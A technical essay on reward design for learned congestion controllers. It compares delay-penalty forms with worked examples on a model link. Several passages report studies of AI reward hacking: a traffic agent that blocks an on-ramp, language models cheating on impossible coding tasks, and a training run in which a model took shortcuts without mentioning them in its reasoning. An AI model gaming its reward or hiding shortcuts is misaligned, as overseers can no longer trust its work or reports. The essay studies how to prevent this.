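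Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its reward, and score higher. In their example, a recommender system's reward counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. As the system optimises this reward, total value rises at first and then falls.

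For a congestion controller, the two attributes are throughput and promptness, which is highest when there is no queue. The theorem doesn't apply to the example link; if it did, training would push queuing delay to its maximum of 200 ms. The theorem requires a cost function under which giving up promptness always allows more throughput, but on this link extra delay doesn't increase throughput once it reaches 2,000 packets per second. The sender can reach that maximum with no queue. A standing queue on this link therefore comes from ties, imprecise control or a badly computed reward.

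The link that alternates between 1,000 and 3,000 packets per second comes closer to fitting the model. Up to a window of 150 packets, a longer queue raises average throughput, so the argument holds and a throughput reward drives the delay up. Beyond 150 packets, more delay again adds no throughput. Delay therefore rises only to the level at which throughput stops increasing, which is below the highest level possible.

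The second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited damage. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. On the example link, the buffer limits the fall. Once the link is full, a longer queue can lower power only to 0.2 before the router starts dropping packets. With an 800-packet buffer, that limit would be 0.11.

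Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two changes to the set-up help. The example link does not meet some of the assumptions in their proofs, but both ideas still apply.

- The agent may be barred from changing the attributes its reward omits. A sender that starts with a window of 50, and may raise its throughput only while queuing delay stays at zero, would climb to 100 and stop. It would have to measure queuing delay to obey the rule, so this is no easier than putting delay in the reward.
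- A person can revise the reward as the agent goes along, so that it always counts whatever matters most at that point. Here that would mean rewarding throughput until the link is full and low delay after that.

### A proxy that holds until training begins

Designers usually pick a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build on this in *Correlated Proxies* by defining a proxy relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. It is hackable if some policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy.

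Suppose the base policy on the example link splits its time equally among windows of 50, 100 and 150 packets. If we ignore the brief transitions between windows, the correlation between throughput and power is 0.76. Without the 150-packet window, the correlation would be 1, because throughput and power both rise in proportion to the window up to one BDP. Above one BDP, throughput stays constant while power falls.

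The base policy has an average power of 0.72. A sender that always uses a window of 500 has the highest possible throughput but a power of 0.2. Always using a window of 100 also maximises throughput, with a power of 1, but throughput is hackable under this definition if even one policy that maximises it has lower power than the base policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Aurora's reward fails the stricter definition because it ranks windows of 98 and 500 in the wrong order. It meets the less strict one, at least among fixed windows, because only a window of 100 maximises the reward.

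The result also depends on the base policy. If CUBIC ran alone on the example link, its window would move between about 350 and 500. Throughput is constant over that range, so it would have no correlation with power and wouldn't qualify as a proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on a road-traffic simulation from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Cars join a highway from an on-ramp. A trained program drives a few of them, and the rest follow a standard model of human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds accompany shorter commutes. A program trained to maximise average speed stops its cars on the on-ramp, so the many more cars already on the highway never have to slow down for them. This raises average speed, but everyone on the ramp waits indefinitely.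 The wireless devices in *KISS* similarly raised total throughput by starving their neighbours.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp for good. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the new policy spends time in situations that were rare under the base policy. The size of the penalty depends on the chi-squared divergence, χ². To calculate it, one divides how often each situation occurs under the new policy by how often it occurred under the base policy, averages this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracts 1. They proved that

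gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

where r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. If training can make the right-hand side positive, the true reward must have improved, even if nobody can measure it.

On the example link, the remedy helps but has limits. The penalty rules out a window of 500 because the base policy never uses it, which makes the ratio there infinite. The policy that maximises the right-hand side drops the window of 50 and divides its time equally between 100 and 150.

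| Policy | Average throughput (packets/s) | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy (50, 100 and 150 equally) | 1,667 | 0.72 |
| Always 500 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| With the penalty (100 and 150 equally) | 2,000 | 0.83 |
| Always 100 | 2,000 | 1.00 |

The formula guarantees that power will rise by at least 0.32 standard deviations, and it actually rises by 0.53. But some of the base policy's queue remains, because the penalty can't move the sender from a window of 150 to one of 100 when the two have the same throughput and were equally common under the base policy.

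The traffic results follow the same order. The true reward is negative, so scores closer to zero are better. In thousands, the base policy scored −2.28 and a policy trained only on speed scored −57.38. With the penalty, the score was −1.15, close to the −0.93 of a policy trained directly on commute time. These are medians over five training runs, using the best-performing penalty weight. Finding that weight takes some knowledge of the true reward, which a designer who relies on a proxy may lack. A congestion-control designer with a simulator would have it, because they could measure the queue directly.

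Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which compares the two policies' actions at each step instead of the situations they end up in. In the traffic simulation, the better version of this penalty reached −1.29, almost as good as the penalty on situations. In simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, it brought essentially no improvement over the base policy, while the penalty on situations did bring one. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that small changes in action can add up to very different situations. Likewise, a sender that raises its rate once by 2.5% and then holds it takes almost the same actions as one that always holds, yet it fills the example link's buffer in eight seconds.

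None of the five test environments is a computer network, so we don't yet know what a good base policy for congestion control would be. CUBIC looks like a poor choice wherever buffers are large, because it keeps them nearly full, and a policy that stays close to CUBIC does the same.

### Gaming or omission

It is debatable whether a standing queue counts as reward hacking in the common sense of an agent gaming its reward. The designer may simply have left something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts, which are incomplete because drafters can't foresee everything or because some terms would cost too much to enforce. Rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, including engineering limits on what a designer can reward. On this view, the sender did what its reward specified. It delivered 2,000 packets per second, and its queue of 400 packets did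 not increase its reward.

The other reading is that the tie itself is the fault. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reducing a complex goal to one score gives very different behaviours the same value, and that training then favours whichever is easiest to achieve. In one of their examples, a valid proof and a fabricated argument receive the same mark. Windows of 100 and 500 also receive the same reward, and a sender that can't control its window precisely can stay somewhere above 100 more easily than exactly at 100. By this account, a sender that aims high is exploiting the reward's failure to distinguish between these windows.

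It is more useful for a designer to ask whether a longer queue increases the reward. If the reward is packets per second on a steady link, it doesn't, so "omission" is the better word and adding a delay term is the natural repair. If the reward counts packets per RTT, filling the buffer makes the reward five times as large without delivering more data. That is much closer to gaming, and the repair is to correct the count, because a delay penalty would first have to cancel the fivefold advantage. The alternating link falls in between, because the queue there does help deliver more data but adds delay that the designer never weighed.

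Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards by type. Some give the right goals the wrong weights, some use a different quantity to represent the goal, and some measure the right quantity over too small an area. A sender's reward can have the last fault even when it includes delay, because the sender's ACKs reflect the delay of its own packets, not those of a phone call sharing the queue.

### Whether better optimisers do worse

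A more capable agent may be more likely to find a flaw in its reward. Pan and colleagues tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, but also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some network size. In the traffic simulation, cars controlled by smaller networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, while those controlled by larger networks learned to block the ramp.

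Another case, the Atari game *Riverraid*, had the opposite result. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score.

On the example link, greater skill can reduce delay or increase it, depending on where the reward has its maximum. With a reward of packets per second, a sender with imprecise control does best to aim above 100, while one with perfect control can aim for exactly 100 and leave no queue, though the reward doesn't require it to. With a reward of packets per RTT, a more skilled sender only fills the buffer sooner.

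Newer evidence comes from language models and is also mixed. In experiments described in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. The cheating generalised more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. By contrast, *Reward Hacking*, a summary of test results from the developer Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, against 45% for the earlier, weaker Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models differ in much more than capability, including how Anthropic trained them, so the comparison shows that stronger models needn't cheat more but is weak evidence about the effect of capability alone. Pan and colleagues' experiments are better controlled, though they used much smaller networks.

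One proposed solution is to limit how hard the agent optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works on this approach. On the example link, a designer could start from a small window and stop training as soon as throughput stops rising, which happens at about 100 packets. The result depends on the starting window, because an agent that begins at 500 packets already has the maximum throughput, so training would stop at once with the buffer full. Capping the window instead limits the available policies, but the right cap depends on the BDP, which varies between paths.

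### A penalty is also a proxy

A designer has to attach a penalty to something measurable, and training can lower the measurement without changing what the designer cares about. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an example. Google analysed an existing run in which training had acted on the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, to estimate the effects of such training.

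During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

This was a single small run, separate from any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the silence about shortcuts, acting like a penalty on mentioning them. It is unclear from the comparison whether the pressure also caused the rise in suspicious solutions, but there is no sign in the figures that the model took fewer shortcuts.

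An RTT penalty can fail to penalize queuing delay. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the current RTT minus the lowest RTT of the past 10 seconds. If a sender holds a window of 300 packets for more than 10 seconds, its lowest recent RTT will be 150 ms, the same as its current RTT. The penalty is then zero even though 200 packets are still in the queue, and the sender gets the same reward as it would with a window of 100 packets.

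## Choosing the form of the delay penalty

Because packets beyond a window of 100 only add delay on the example link, almost any penalty that grows with delay makes 100 the best window. The forms in use differ in how heavily they penalize the extra packets and in how well one setting works on paths of different speeds and lengths. One form doesn't penalize a queue that has stopped growing. Each form also has its own scale, so scores can only be compared under the same form.

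### A fixed price for each millisecond

The simplest form subtracts a multiple of RTT:

reward = a × throughput − b × RTT.

Aurora's reward has this form, with a = 10, b = 1,000 and an additional term for loss. Windows of 100, 300 and 500 packets give rewards of 19,950, 19,850 and 19,750. Each packet in the queue, from the first to the four-hundredth, lowers the reward by half a point. The penalty depends on the level of RTT, so it applies in every interval, and a queue that lasts ten seconds incurs ten times the total penalty of one that lasts a second.

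On a single path, penalizing the whole RTT is equivalent to penalizing only queuing delay, because the base RTT is a constant that the sender can't change. Using the whole RTT also avoids having to estimate the base RTT. But when an agent trains on many paths, a path with a base RTT of 250 ms and no queue gets the same penalty as the example link with a full buffer, and the agent has to learn which part of the penalty it can reduce.

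Differences in link speed cause more trouble, because a value of b that hardly matters on a fast link can outweigh the rest of the reward on a slow one. On a link 100 times slower than the example link, with the same base RTT, full throughput earns only 200 points. Each queued packet adds 50 ms of delay and subtracts 50 points, so four packets cancel the whole throughput reward. On the example link, that would take 40,000 packets.

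### Logarithms of throughput and delay

Logarithms reduce this dependence on speed:

reward = log(throughput) − β × log(delay).

With a logarithmic reward, doubling the throughput adds the same amount on a slow link as on a fast one, and doubling the delay subtracts the same amount whether the delay was 1 ms or 100 ms. Sivakumar and colleagues use this form with β = 0.75, after struggling to find a linear weight that suited all their training links. They measure throughput in megabytes per second and delay in milliseconds, and add 0.00001 to each because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

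A designer also has to choose which delay goes inside the logarithm. Sivakumar and colleagues use queuing delay, which is zero when the queue is empty. The table compares that choice with two others, using natural logarithms and the same β.

| Delay inside the logarithm | Window 100 | Window 101 | Window 300 | Window 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queuing delay + 0.00001 ms | 9.73 | 1.62 | −2.36 | −2.88 |
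| Queuing delay + 0.5 ms | 1.62 | 1.10 | −2.36 | −2.88 |
| RTT | −1.84 | −1.84 | −2.66 | −3.04 |

With the tiny constant, the first packet in the queue lowers the reward by 8.1 points, and the next 399 together lower it by 4.5. An agent with perfect measurements would get a higher reward for sending one packet per second with no queue than for filling the link with one packet waiting. The effect is usually milder in practice because measured delays are rarely exactly zero, but then random jitter of a fraction of a millisecond determines the size of the reward. A constant about as large as the jitter, as in the middle row, avoids this.

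Both versions that use queuing delay only weakly penalize growth in a queue that is already long. Going from 300 to 500 packets lowers the reward by about half a point, no more than going from half a millisecond of queuing delay to one. An agent that starts with a full buffer and drains 50 packets gains only 0.1, so early in training it may get little sign that draining the queue helps.

With RTT inside the logarithm, the penalties for small errors on either side of 100 packets are much better balanced. One packet too many lowers the reward by 0.007, and one too few lowers it by 0.010. If β were 1, the reward would be the logarithm of throughput divided by RTT, so it would rank windows exactly as power does. With β at 0.75, halving the throughput lowers the reward as much as multiplying RTT by 2.5. The weakness of this form is that it penalizes the same queuing delay less on long paths. Adding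 10 ms of queuing lowers the reward by 0.14 when the base RTT is 50 ms but by 0.04 when it is 200 ms, although the queue delays a phone call by 10 ms in both cases.

### Copa's objective

A hand-written controller called Copa comes from a closely related objective. Arun and Balakrishnan, in *Copa*, start from

U = log λ − δ log d,

where λ is the sender's throughput and d is the packet's delay minus the propagation delay, the part due to distance. The constant δ sets how much delay matters. In the derivation, d includes the time the link takes to transmit the packet itself, which is half a millisecond on the example link. This keeps the logarithm finite when the queue is empty, as in the middle row of the table. With Copa's default δ of 0.5, throughput in packets per second and delay in milliseconds, windows of 100, 300 and 500 score 7.95, 5.30 and 4.95.

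Arun and Balakrishnan then assume that packets arrive at random, as in the M/M/1 model. If the link can forward μ packets per second, the average delay d is 1/(μ − λ), so for a single sender

U = log λ + δ log(μ − λ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/λ = δ/(μ − λ), or λ = 1/(δd). Copa replaces d with the measured queuing delay and uses the result as its target rate. Copa shrinks the window if the current rate is above the target and grows it otherwise.

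The rule also fixes the queue length. By Little's result, the number of packets waiting is the rate times the queuing delay, which equals 1/δ at the target. The default δ of 0.5 therefore gives a queue of two packets, or 1 ms on the example link. Arun and Balakrishnan considered a δ of 1, which would leave one packet waiting on average, but found that uneven packet spacing would then often leave the link idle. In steady operation, Copa's queue swings between zero and about five packets every five RTTs.

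The model underestimates throughput for a lone sender. With δ at 0.5, its best rate is only two thirds of the link's capacity, because it assumes that packets arrive at random, which requires spare capacity. Arun and Balakrishnan point out that packets from a few senders don't arrive at random, and that Copa uses nearly the whole link in such cases. In tests on real Internet paths, Copa had almost as much throughput as CUBIC and BBR, with between a half and a tenth of their queuing delay. These results are good evidence for the target rate, but weaker evidence that an agent trained on U would do as well, because Copa never searches for the maximum of U while it runs.

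### A ratio with a free margin

A reward can also multiply throughput by a factor that falls as RTT rises. *CCLab* attributes this version to Orca and to Canopy, a later learned controller whose training includes formal checks on its behaviour:

reward = D × (throughput − λ × loss) / maximum bandwidth.

Here λ is the weight on loss. The factor D is 1 while RTT is at most γ times the minimum RTT, and γ × minimum RTT / RTT above that. If γ is 1 and there is no loss, the reward is Kleinrock's normalised power. A larger γ lets the sender add some delay without penalty.

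The margin allows a queuing delay of (γ − 1) times the minimum RTT, which corresponds to a queue of (γ − 1) BDPs. If γ is 1.25, the sender on the example link can keep 25 packets in the queue, adding 12.5 ms of delay, without lowering the reward. Windows of 100, 300 and 500 packets receive rewards of 1, 0.42 and 0.25. The first packet beyond the margin lowers the reward by 0.008, and the last one before the buffer is full lowers it by 0.0005, so under this penalty too, each added packet lowers the reward by less as the queue grows.

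A margin helps the sender whose window lands 20 packets above or below its target. If γ is 1.4 and the sender aims for 120 packets, it gets a window of either 100 or 140 and earns the full reward either way. Without a margin, the 140-packet window would score only 0.71. But all windows within the margin earn the same reward, as they do when only throughput is rewarded, so the agent has the same reasons to aim high. A designer should expect a trained sender to use much of the margin and should choose γ accordingly.

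Because γ multiplies the minimum RTT, long paths get a larger margin in milliseconds. With γ at 1.25, the reward allows 2.5 ms of queuing without penalty on a path with a 10 ms base RTT, and 50 ms on a path with a 200 ms base RTT. Overestimating the minimum RTT widens the margin further. NVIDIA's reward for data-centre senders uses a target that combines RTT and sending rate instead of an unpenalized margin.

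Multiplication causes a less obvious problem when losses are heavy. If the loss penalty exceeds throughput, the reward is negative, and multiplying it by a smaller D brings it closer to zero. For example, a reward of −0.2 with an empty queue would become −0.05 with a full buffer on the example link and γ at 1.25, so the longer queue would score better. Preventing the bracketed term from going below zero would remove this incentive.

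Two controllers can share a reward formula and still behave differently, as Orca and Canopy do. *CCLab* ran both on simulated links with changing capacity, a 10 ms link delay and a buffer of two BDPs. Without interference, Orca used 81% of the bandwidth with an average queuing delay of 4.3 ms, while Canopy used 94% with 19.2 ms. The formal checks in Canopy's training and the values of the constants may each account for some of the difference.

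### The growth of RTT

The forms so far penalise the level of delay. PCC Vivace instead penalises its growth. For each monitor interval, it computes

utility = xᵗ − b × x × (dRTT/dT) − c × x × loss,

where x is the sending rate in megabits per second and dRTT/dT is the RTT gradient, the number of seconds by which RTT rises per second of sending. The default constants are t = 0.9, b = 900 and c = 11.35. If a lone sender exceeds the link's capacity by 5%, RTT rises by 50 ms every second, which is a gradient of 0.05.

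Dong and colleagues chose the gradient because RTT can keep rising even after a sender correctly slows down. Suppose a sender on the example link transmits 4,000 packets per second for 50 ms and then 3,000 for another 50 ms. Both rates exceed the capacity of 2,000, so the queue grows throughout. The average RTT rises from 75 ms in the first interval to about 113 ms in the second, so a penalty on the level of RTT would be larger for the slower rate. The gradient falls from 1 to 0.5, so a penalty on the gradient correctly favours the slower rate.

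This argument is strong for Vivace, which compares the scores of individual intervals and has no other way to judge a rate. It is weaker for a trained agent because the agent's return also counts later intervals, where the slower rate leads to a shorter queue and a smaller penalty. Aurora, for example, was trained with a penalty on the level of latency and learned to keep delay low.

The drawback of using the gradient is that it is zero whenever the queue is steady, however long the queue is. If a sender holds its rate at 24 megabits per second, windows of 100, 300 and 500 packets all have a utility of 17.5. Any incentive to shorten the queue has to come from how the formula treats a falling RTT.

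### Whether draining the queue earns a reward

When a queue drains, the RTT gradient is negative. Subtracting a negative number raises the utility, so Vivace's published formula rewards draining.

Meng, Rozen Schiff and colleagues (2020) treat negative gradients as zero in *PCC Proteus*, a successor to Vivace. They made this change because they found that rewarding senders for draining the queue made them cut their rates far below capacity and slowed their convergence. The Vivace code in WebRTC (2018), open-source software for live audio and video, takes a third approach and counts negative gradients only down to a limit, set to −0.1 in its constants.

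The next table shows the utility of sending at different rates under each of the three rules while the example link has 200 packets in its queue. All three rules use Vivace's constants.

| Treatment of negative gradients | Half of capacity | 10% below capacity | At capacity | 5% above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full | 5,409 | 1,960 | 17.5 | −1,116 |
| Counted down to −0.1 | 1,089 | 1,960 | 17.5 | −1,116 |
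| Ignored | 9.4 | 15.9 | 17.5 | −1,116 |

When the formula counts negative gradients in full, the best rate is about half the link's capacity, which fits what Meng and colleagues observed. At that rate, the queue would drain in 0.2 seconds. With the limit of −0.1, the best rate is 10% below capacity, and the queue drains in one second. When the formula ignores negative gradients, the best rate is exactly the link's capacity, so the queue stays the same length. This is true even with a full buffer, where sending faster would cause losses, sending more slowly would lower the first term, and sending at capacity would keep 400 packets waiting.

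Proteus still kept its queue short when Meng and colleagues ran it alone on a 50 megabit per second link. With buffers of 150 kilobytes or more, the 95th percentile of its added delay was less than a tenth of the delay a full buffer would add. One likely reason is that Proteus, like Vivace, tests pairs of rates. Near the link's capacity, the higher rate makes RTT grow and scores very badly, so the sender backs off to a few per cent below capacity and any queue drains as a side effect. A trained neural network given the same reward needn't run such tests, so a designer can't assume that its queue would drain too.

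### The gradient over a whole transfer

How these penalties add up over many steps also matters for a trained agent. A penalty of b times the change in RTT during a step becomes a reward when RTT falls. If all steps are equally long and there is no discounting, the intermediate changes cancel and the total penalty is b times the difference between the last RTT and the first. A sender that builds a 100 ms queue at the start of a transfer and drains it just before the end therefore receives no net penalty, whether the transfer takes ten seconds or an hour.

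Discounting changes this. If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive RTTs and γ is now the discount factor, then over an unending transfer

Σ γᵏ (Rₖ₊₁ − Rₖ) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ Rₖ₊₁ − R₀.

The left side is the discounted sum of the changes in RTT. On the right, R₀ is fixed before the agent acts, and the remaining term is a penalty on the level of RTT, multiplied by 1 − γ. A gradient penalty with weight b therefore gives the agent the same incentives as a linear penalty with weight (1 − γ)b, which is b/100 when γ is 0.99. Vivace's formula also multiplies the gradient by the sending rate, so the equivalence is only approximate there.

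None of this holds if the reward ignores negative gradients. The agent is then penalized once for building the 100 ms queue, but it isn't penalized for keeping the queue or rewarded for draining it. To keep the gradient's quick feedback without this weakness, a designer can count both positive and negative gradients or add a small penalty on the level of queuing delay.

### Slow growth and noise filters

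RTT also varies for reasons unrelated to congestion, such as retransmissions on a wireless link or processing delays in the sender's computer. Vivace therefore treats any gradient smaller than 0.01 as zero, but this filter also hides slow queue growth. A sender that exceeds the example link's capacity by just under 1% adds almost 10 ms of queuing delay every second and fills the buffer in about 20 seconds. During that time, its utility is 17.6, compared with 17.5 at capacity, because it is sending faster. Without the filter, the penalty would reduce its utility by about 218 in every interval.

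Vivace is partly protected because its trials at 5% above its current rate usually exceed the filter's threshold, but an agent that can hold a rate 0.9% above capacity doesn't have this protection.

Meng and colleagues found a fixed threshold ineffective when RTT fluctuates rapidly. In each interval, Proteus fits a straight line to the RTT measurements and ignores the slope if it is smaller than the typical error of the fit. Because this could hide a slow, persistent rise, Proteus also records the average RTT of each of the last six intervals and checks the trend across them. It counts the slope only when that trend is at least two typical deviations from its own moving average. On the example link, with 50 ms intervals, a 1% excess raises RTT by only 0.5 ms per interval but by 2.5 ms from the first of six intervals to the last, which is easier to detect.

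Proteus compares the trend with a moving average, so a rise that lasts long enough becomes part of the average and may again go uncounted. Meng and colleagues describe these filters as heuristics with no performance guarantee. In a second mode for background transfers, Proteus adds a penalty on the standard deviation of RTT within an interval. This penalty helps it detect other senders, but it is also zero when the queue is steady.

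A gradient term may not guarantee low delay in practice. When Arun and Balakrishnan tested Vivace-Latency on real Internet paths, its queuing delay on one path from São Paulo sometimes exceeded 10 seconds. Even after they removed all runs above 2 seconds, its average was 156 ms, well above Copa's. They don't report the cause, so we can't attribute the result to the gradient's weakness with steady queues. Noise, other traffic or the way Vivace adjusts its rate could also be responsible.

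### Packets in flight

A sender always knows how many of its own packets are unacknowledged, so a penalty on that number needs no delay measurement at all. *MACC* trains two agents together, one at the sender and one at the router. The sender's reward is

segments acknowledged − bytes in flight − congestion window.

The formula is hard to take literally because its terms have different units. Suppose first that all three are in packets and that each step lasts 0.2 seconds, the length listed among MACC's simulation settings. The example link then delivers 400 packets per step when full, and windows of 100, 300 and 500 score 200, −200 and −600. Below 100, each additional packet in the window adds four deliveries per step and two points of penalty, so the score rises by two. Above 100, it adds the same penalty but no deliveries, so the score falls by two. The score therefore peaks at the right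 window, 100, and drops equally fast on either side.

The answer is wrong on longer paths, where even a sender with no queue needs more packets in flight. With a base RTT of 200 ms, one additional packet adds one delivery per step but raises the penalty by two points. A window of 400, which would just fill the link, scores −400, and a window of 10 scores −10. For any base RTT above 100 ms, the agent maximizes its reward by sending as little as possible. MACC's own simulated bottleneck had a delay of 100 ms, so even with consistent units its reward would have had this problem or come very close to it.

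If bytes in flight are measured in bytes, the problem affects every path of ordinary length. One more 1,500-byte packet on the example link would add 4 to the reward and subtract at least 1,500. MACC nevertheless had higher throughput and lower delay in its simulations than the protocols it ran against. The agent's actions may explain this. Both of its options for the window increase it, so the penalty could do little to keep the window small. The simulations therefore don't show that the reward is sound.

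A designer can repair this form by penalising only the packets above the estimated BDP:

packets in flight − throughput × minimum RTT.

At a window of 300 on the example link, the repaired penalty is 300 − 2,000 × 0.05 = 200, the true number of packets in the queue. On a long path without a queue, it is zero. However, it requires a delay measurement, the minimum RTT, which the original penalty did not. MACC's router agent doesn't need to estimate the minimum RTT because the router can observe its own queue. Its reward subtracts queue length and queuing delay directly.

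### Weights that depend on the path

The paths that a phone uses at the same time often have very different base RTTs. The controller in *Transformer-Based Multipath Congestion Control* computes a reward for each path and adds them up. Each path's reward is

α × P + (1 − α) × throughput,

where P is a delay penalty and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Instead of fixing α in advance, the controller calculates it from the ratio of RTT to minimum RTT and a threshold T for that ratio:

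P = −w × (RTT / minimum RTT − T)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (RTT / minimum RTT − T))).

The constant w scales the penalty, and κ sets how abruptly α changes. As the ratio rises from well below T to well above it, α goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the reward shifts from nearly all throughput to nearly all delay.

Suppose T is 1.5 on the example link, κ is 10, w is 1 and a fully used link has a throughput score of 1. Windows of 100, 300 and 500 packets then score 1.00, −1.50 and −3.50. The penalty is mild close to 100, with a score of 0.94 at a window of 125, but the score drops to 0.50 at 150. Unlike the logarithmic and ratio forms, this one does not weaken for long queues, where each additional 100 packets lowers the score by one point.

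The threshold comes from dividing an allowed RTT by the path's minimum RTT. The allowed RTT starts at a base value and grows with the minimum RTT at a rate the designer chooses. The following table shows the large effect of that rate for an allowed RTT of 75 ms on a path with a minimum RTT of 50 ms.

| Growth in allowed RTT per ms of minimum RTT | Allowed queuing, 50 ms path | Allowed queuing, 100 ms path | Allowed queuing, 200 ms path |
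|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 25 ms | None | None |
| 1 ms | 25 ms | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| 1.5 ms | 25 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms |

If the allowed RTT does not grow with the base RTT, it is 75 ms on every path, and the longer paths exceed it even when their queues are empty. If it grows by 1 ms per millisecond of base RTT, every path is allowed the same queuing delay, which is the fairest setting for other people's traffic. If it grows by 1.5 ms, it reproduces the proportional margin of the ratio form. A designer can choose a fixed limit, a proportional one, or anything in between, but has to tune several constants.

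The moving weight can also fail suddenly. If a route change raises the base RTT from 50 to 100 ms while the sender still uses 50 ms as its minimum, the ratio is 2 even with no queue, and α is above 0.99. The reward is then about −0.5 whether the sender fills the link or sends almost nothing, so the agent has little incentive to send. The controller limits this risk by periodically draining its queue and remeasuring the minimum RTT.

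It also has a rule against excessive caution. If the window hasn't grown for six steps, the controller sets a flag. While the flag is set, raising the window earns +1 and other actions earn −1. Reaching the limits of the window also earns −1. The delay penalty doesn't apply in those steps, so the agent gets the same reward for raising the window whether or not there is a queue. This helps it discover new capacity but adds some delay on a steady link.

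In emulated tests with changing bandwidth, the controller had the highest average useful throughput of the senders compared, 1.75% above the next best multipath algorithm. Separate trials compare versions with and without the Transformer, the type of neural network it uses, but don't test the changing weight in the same way, so they don't show how much the form of the reward contributed.

### Matching the form to the network

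| Form | Suits | Avoid when |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in RTT | Links of similar speed and length, with an agent trained to value later rewards | Link speeds differ by orders of magnitude |
| Logarithm of RTT | Links of very different speeds | Long paths carry calls or games in the same queue |
| Logarithm of queuing delay | Networks where even a short queue is costly | Jitter is large compared with the constant inside the logarithm |
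| Ratio with a free margin | Links with bursts or jitter, where a short queue is acceptable | The margin is too many milliseconds on long paths, or the loss penalty can exceed throughput |
| RTT gradient, counting both directions | Senders that must judge a rate from one interval | The queue can grow too slowly for the noise filter to detect |
| RTT gradient, counting growth only | Senders that keep testing lower rates, or rewards that also penalise the level of delay | It is the only delay term for a trained agent |
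| Packets in flight above the estimated BDP | Senders that control a window and have a reliable minimum RTT | The estimate is unreliable |
| Weights that depend on the path | Devices that use several paths with different base RTTs | There is too little test data to tune the constants |

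## Setting the weight of the penalty

Almost every form of penalty has a constant that sets how much delay counts relative to throughput. On a link that never changes, the constant's value makes no difference. Suppose one sender controls its window perfectly and earns a × throughput − b × RTT on a link that carries C packets per second and has a base RTT of R seconds.

- Below one BDP, each packet added to the window raises throughput by 1/R and leaves RTT unchanged, so the reward rises by a/R.
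- Above one BDP, throughput stays at C and each added packet lengthens RTT by 1/C, so the reward falls by b/C.

The reward is highest at a window of C × R (one BDP) for any positive a and b, so a latency weight of 0.001 gives the same optimum as a weight of a million.

The weight matters when the sender can't have full throughput and an empty queue at once. That happens when capacity varies, when measurements or control are imprecise, or when other senders share the link.

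### Aurora's coefficients

Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, so ten milliseconds of delay cancels the 10 points from one packet per second of throughput. This trade-off is the same on every link, but one packet per second is 1% of the capacity of a link that carries 100 packets per second and only 0.05% of the example link's capacity.

The table shows what a standing queue of 400 packets costs at four link speeds.

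| Link speed (packets/s) | Points for full throughput | Delay from 400 queued packets (s) | Points lost to delay | Loss as a share of throughput points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 400% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 16% |
| 2,000 (example link) | 20,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 1% |

The penalty's share falls with the square of the link's speed, because a faster link both earns more points and clears the same queue sooner. Jay and colleagues chose the coefficients to balance throughput and latency on their training links, which carried 100 to 500 packets per second. In that range the penalty is substantial. On the example link it is close to negligible, and so is the loss term, since losing 5% of all packets subtracts 100 points.

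A 1% penalty would still be enough for a sender with perfect control. With imprecise control, the sender has to weigh the two kinds of error. On the example link, a window one packet too small costs 10/0.05 = 200 points, and a window one packet too large costs 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 points. The best target is the one at which the window falls short with probability

(b/C) / (a/R + b/C),

the same rule a shop uses to decide how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain. With Aurora's coefficients this probability is 0.25%. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 packets, the sender should aim for about 128 packets, which leaves an average queuing delay of 14 ms.

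In the earlier case, where the window lands 20 packets above or below its target, the two errors reduce the reward equally at a latency coefficient of 400,000. At any lower coefficient, the best target is 120 packets and the link is always full, while at any higher one, the best target is 80 packets and the sender averages only 1,600 packets per second.

### A weight that works like a switch

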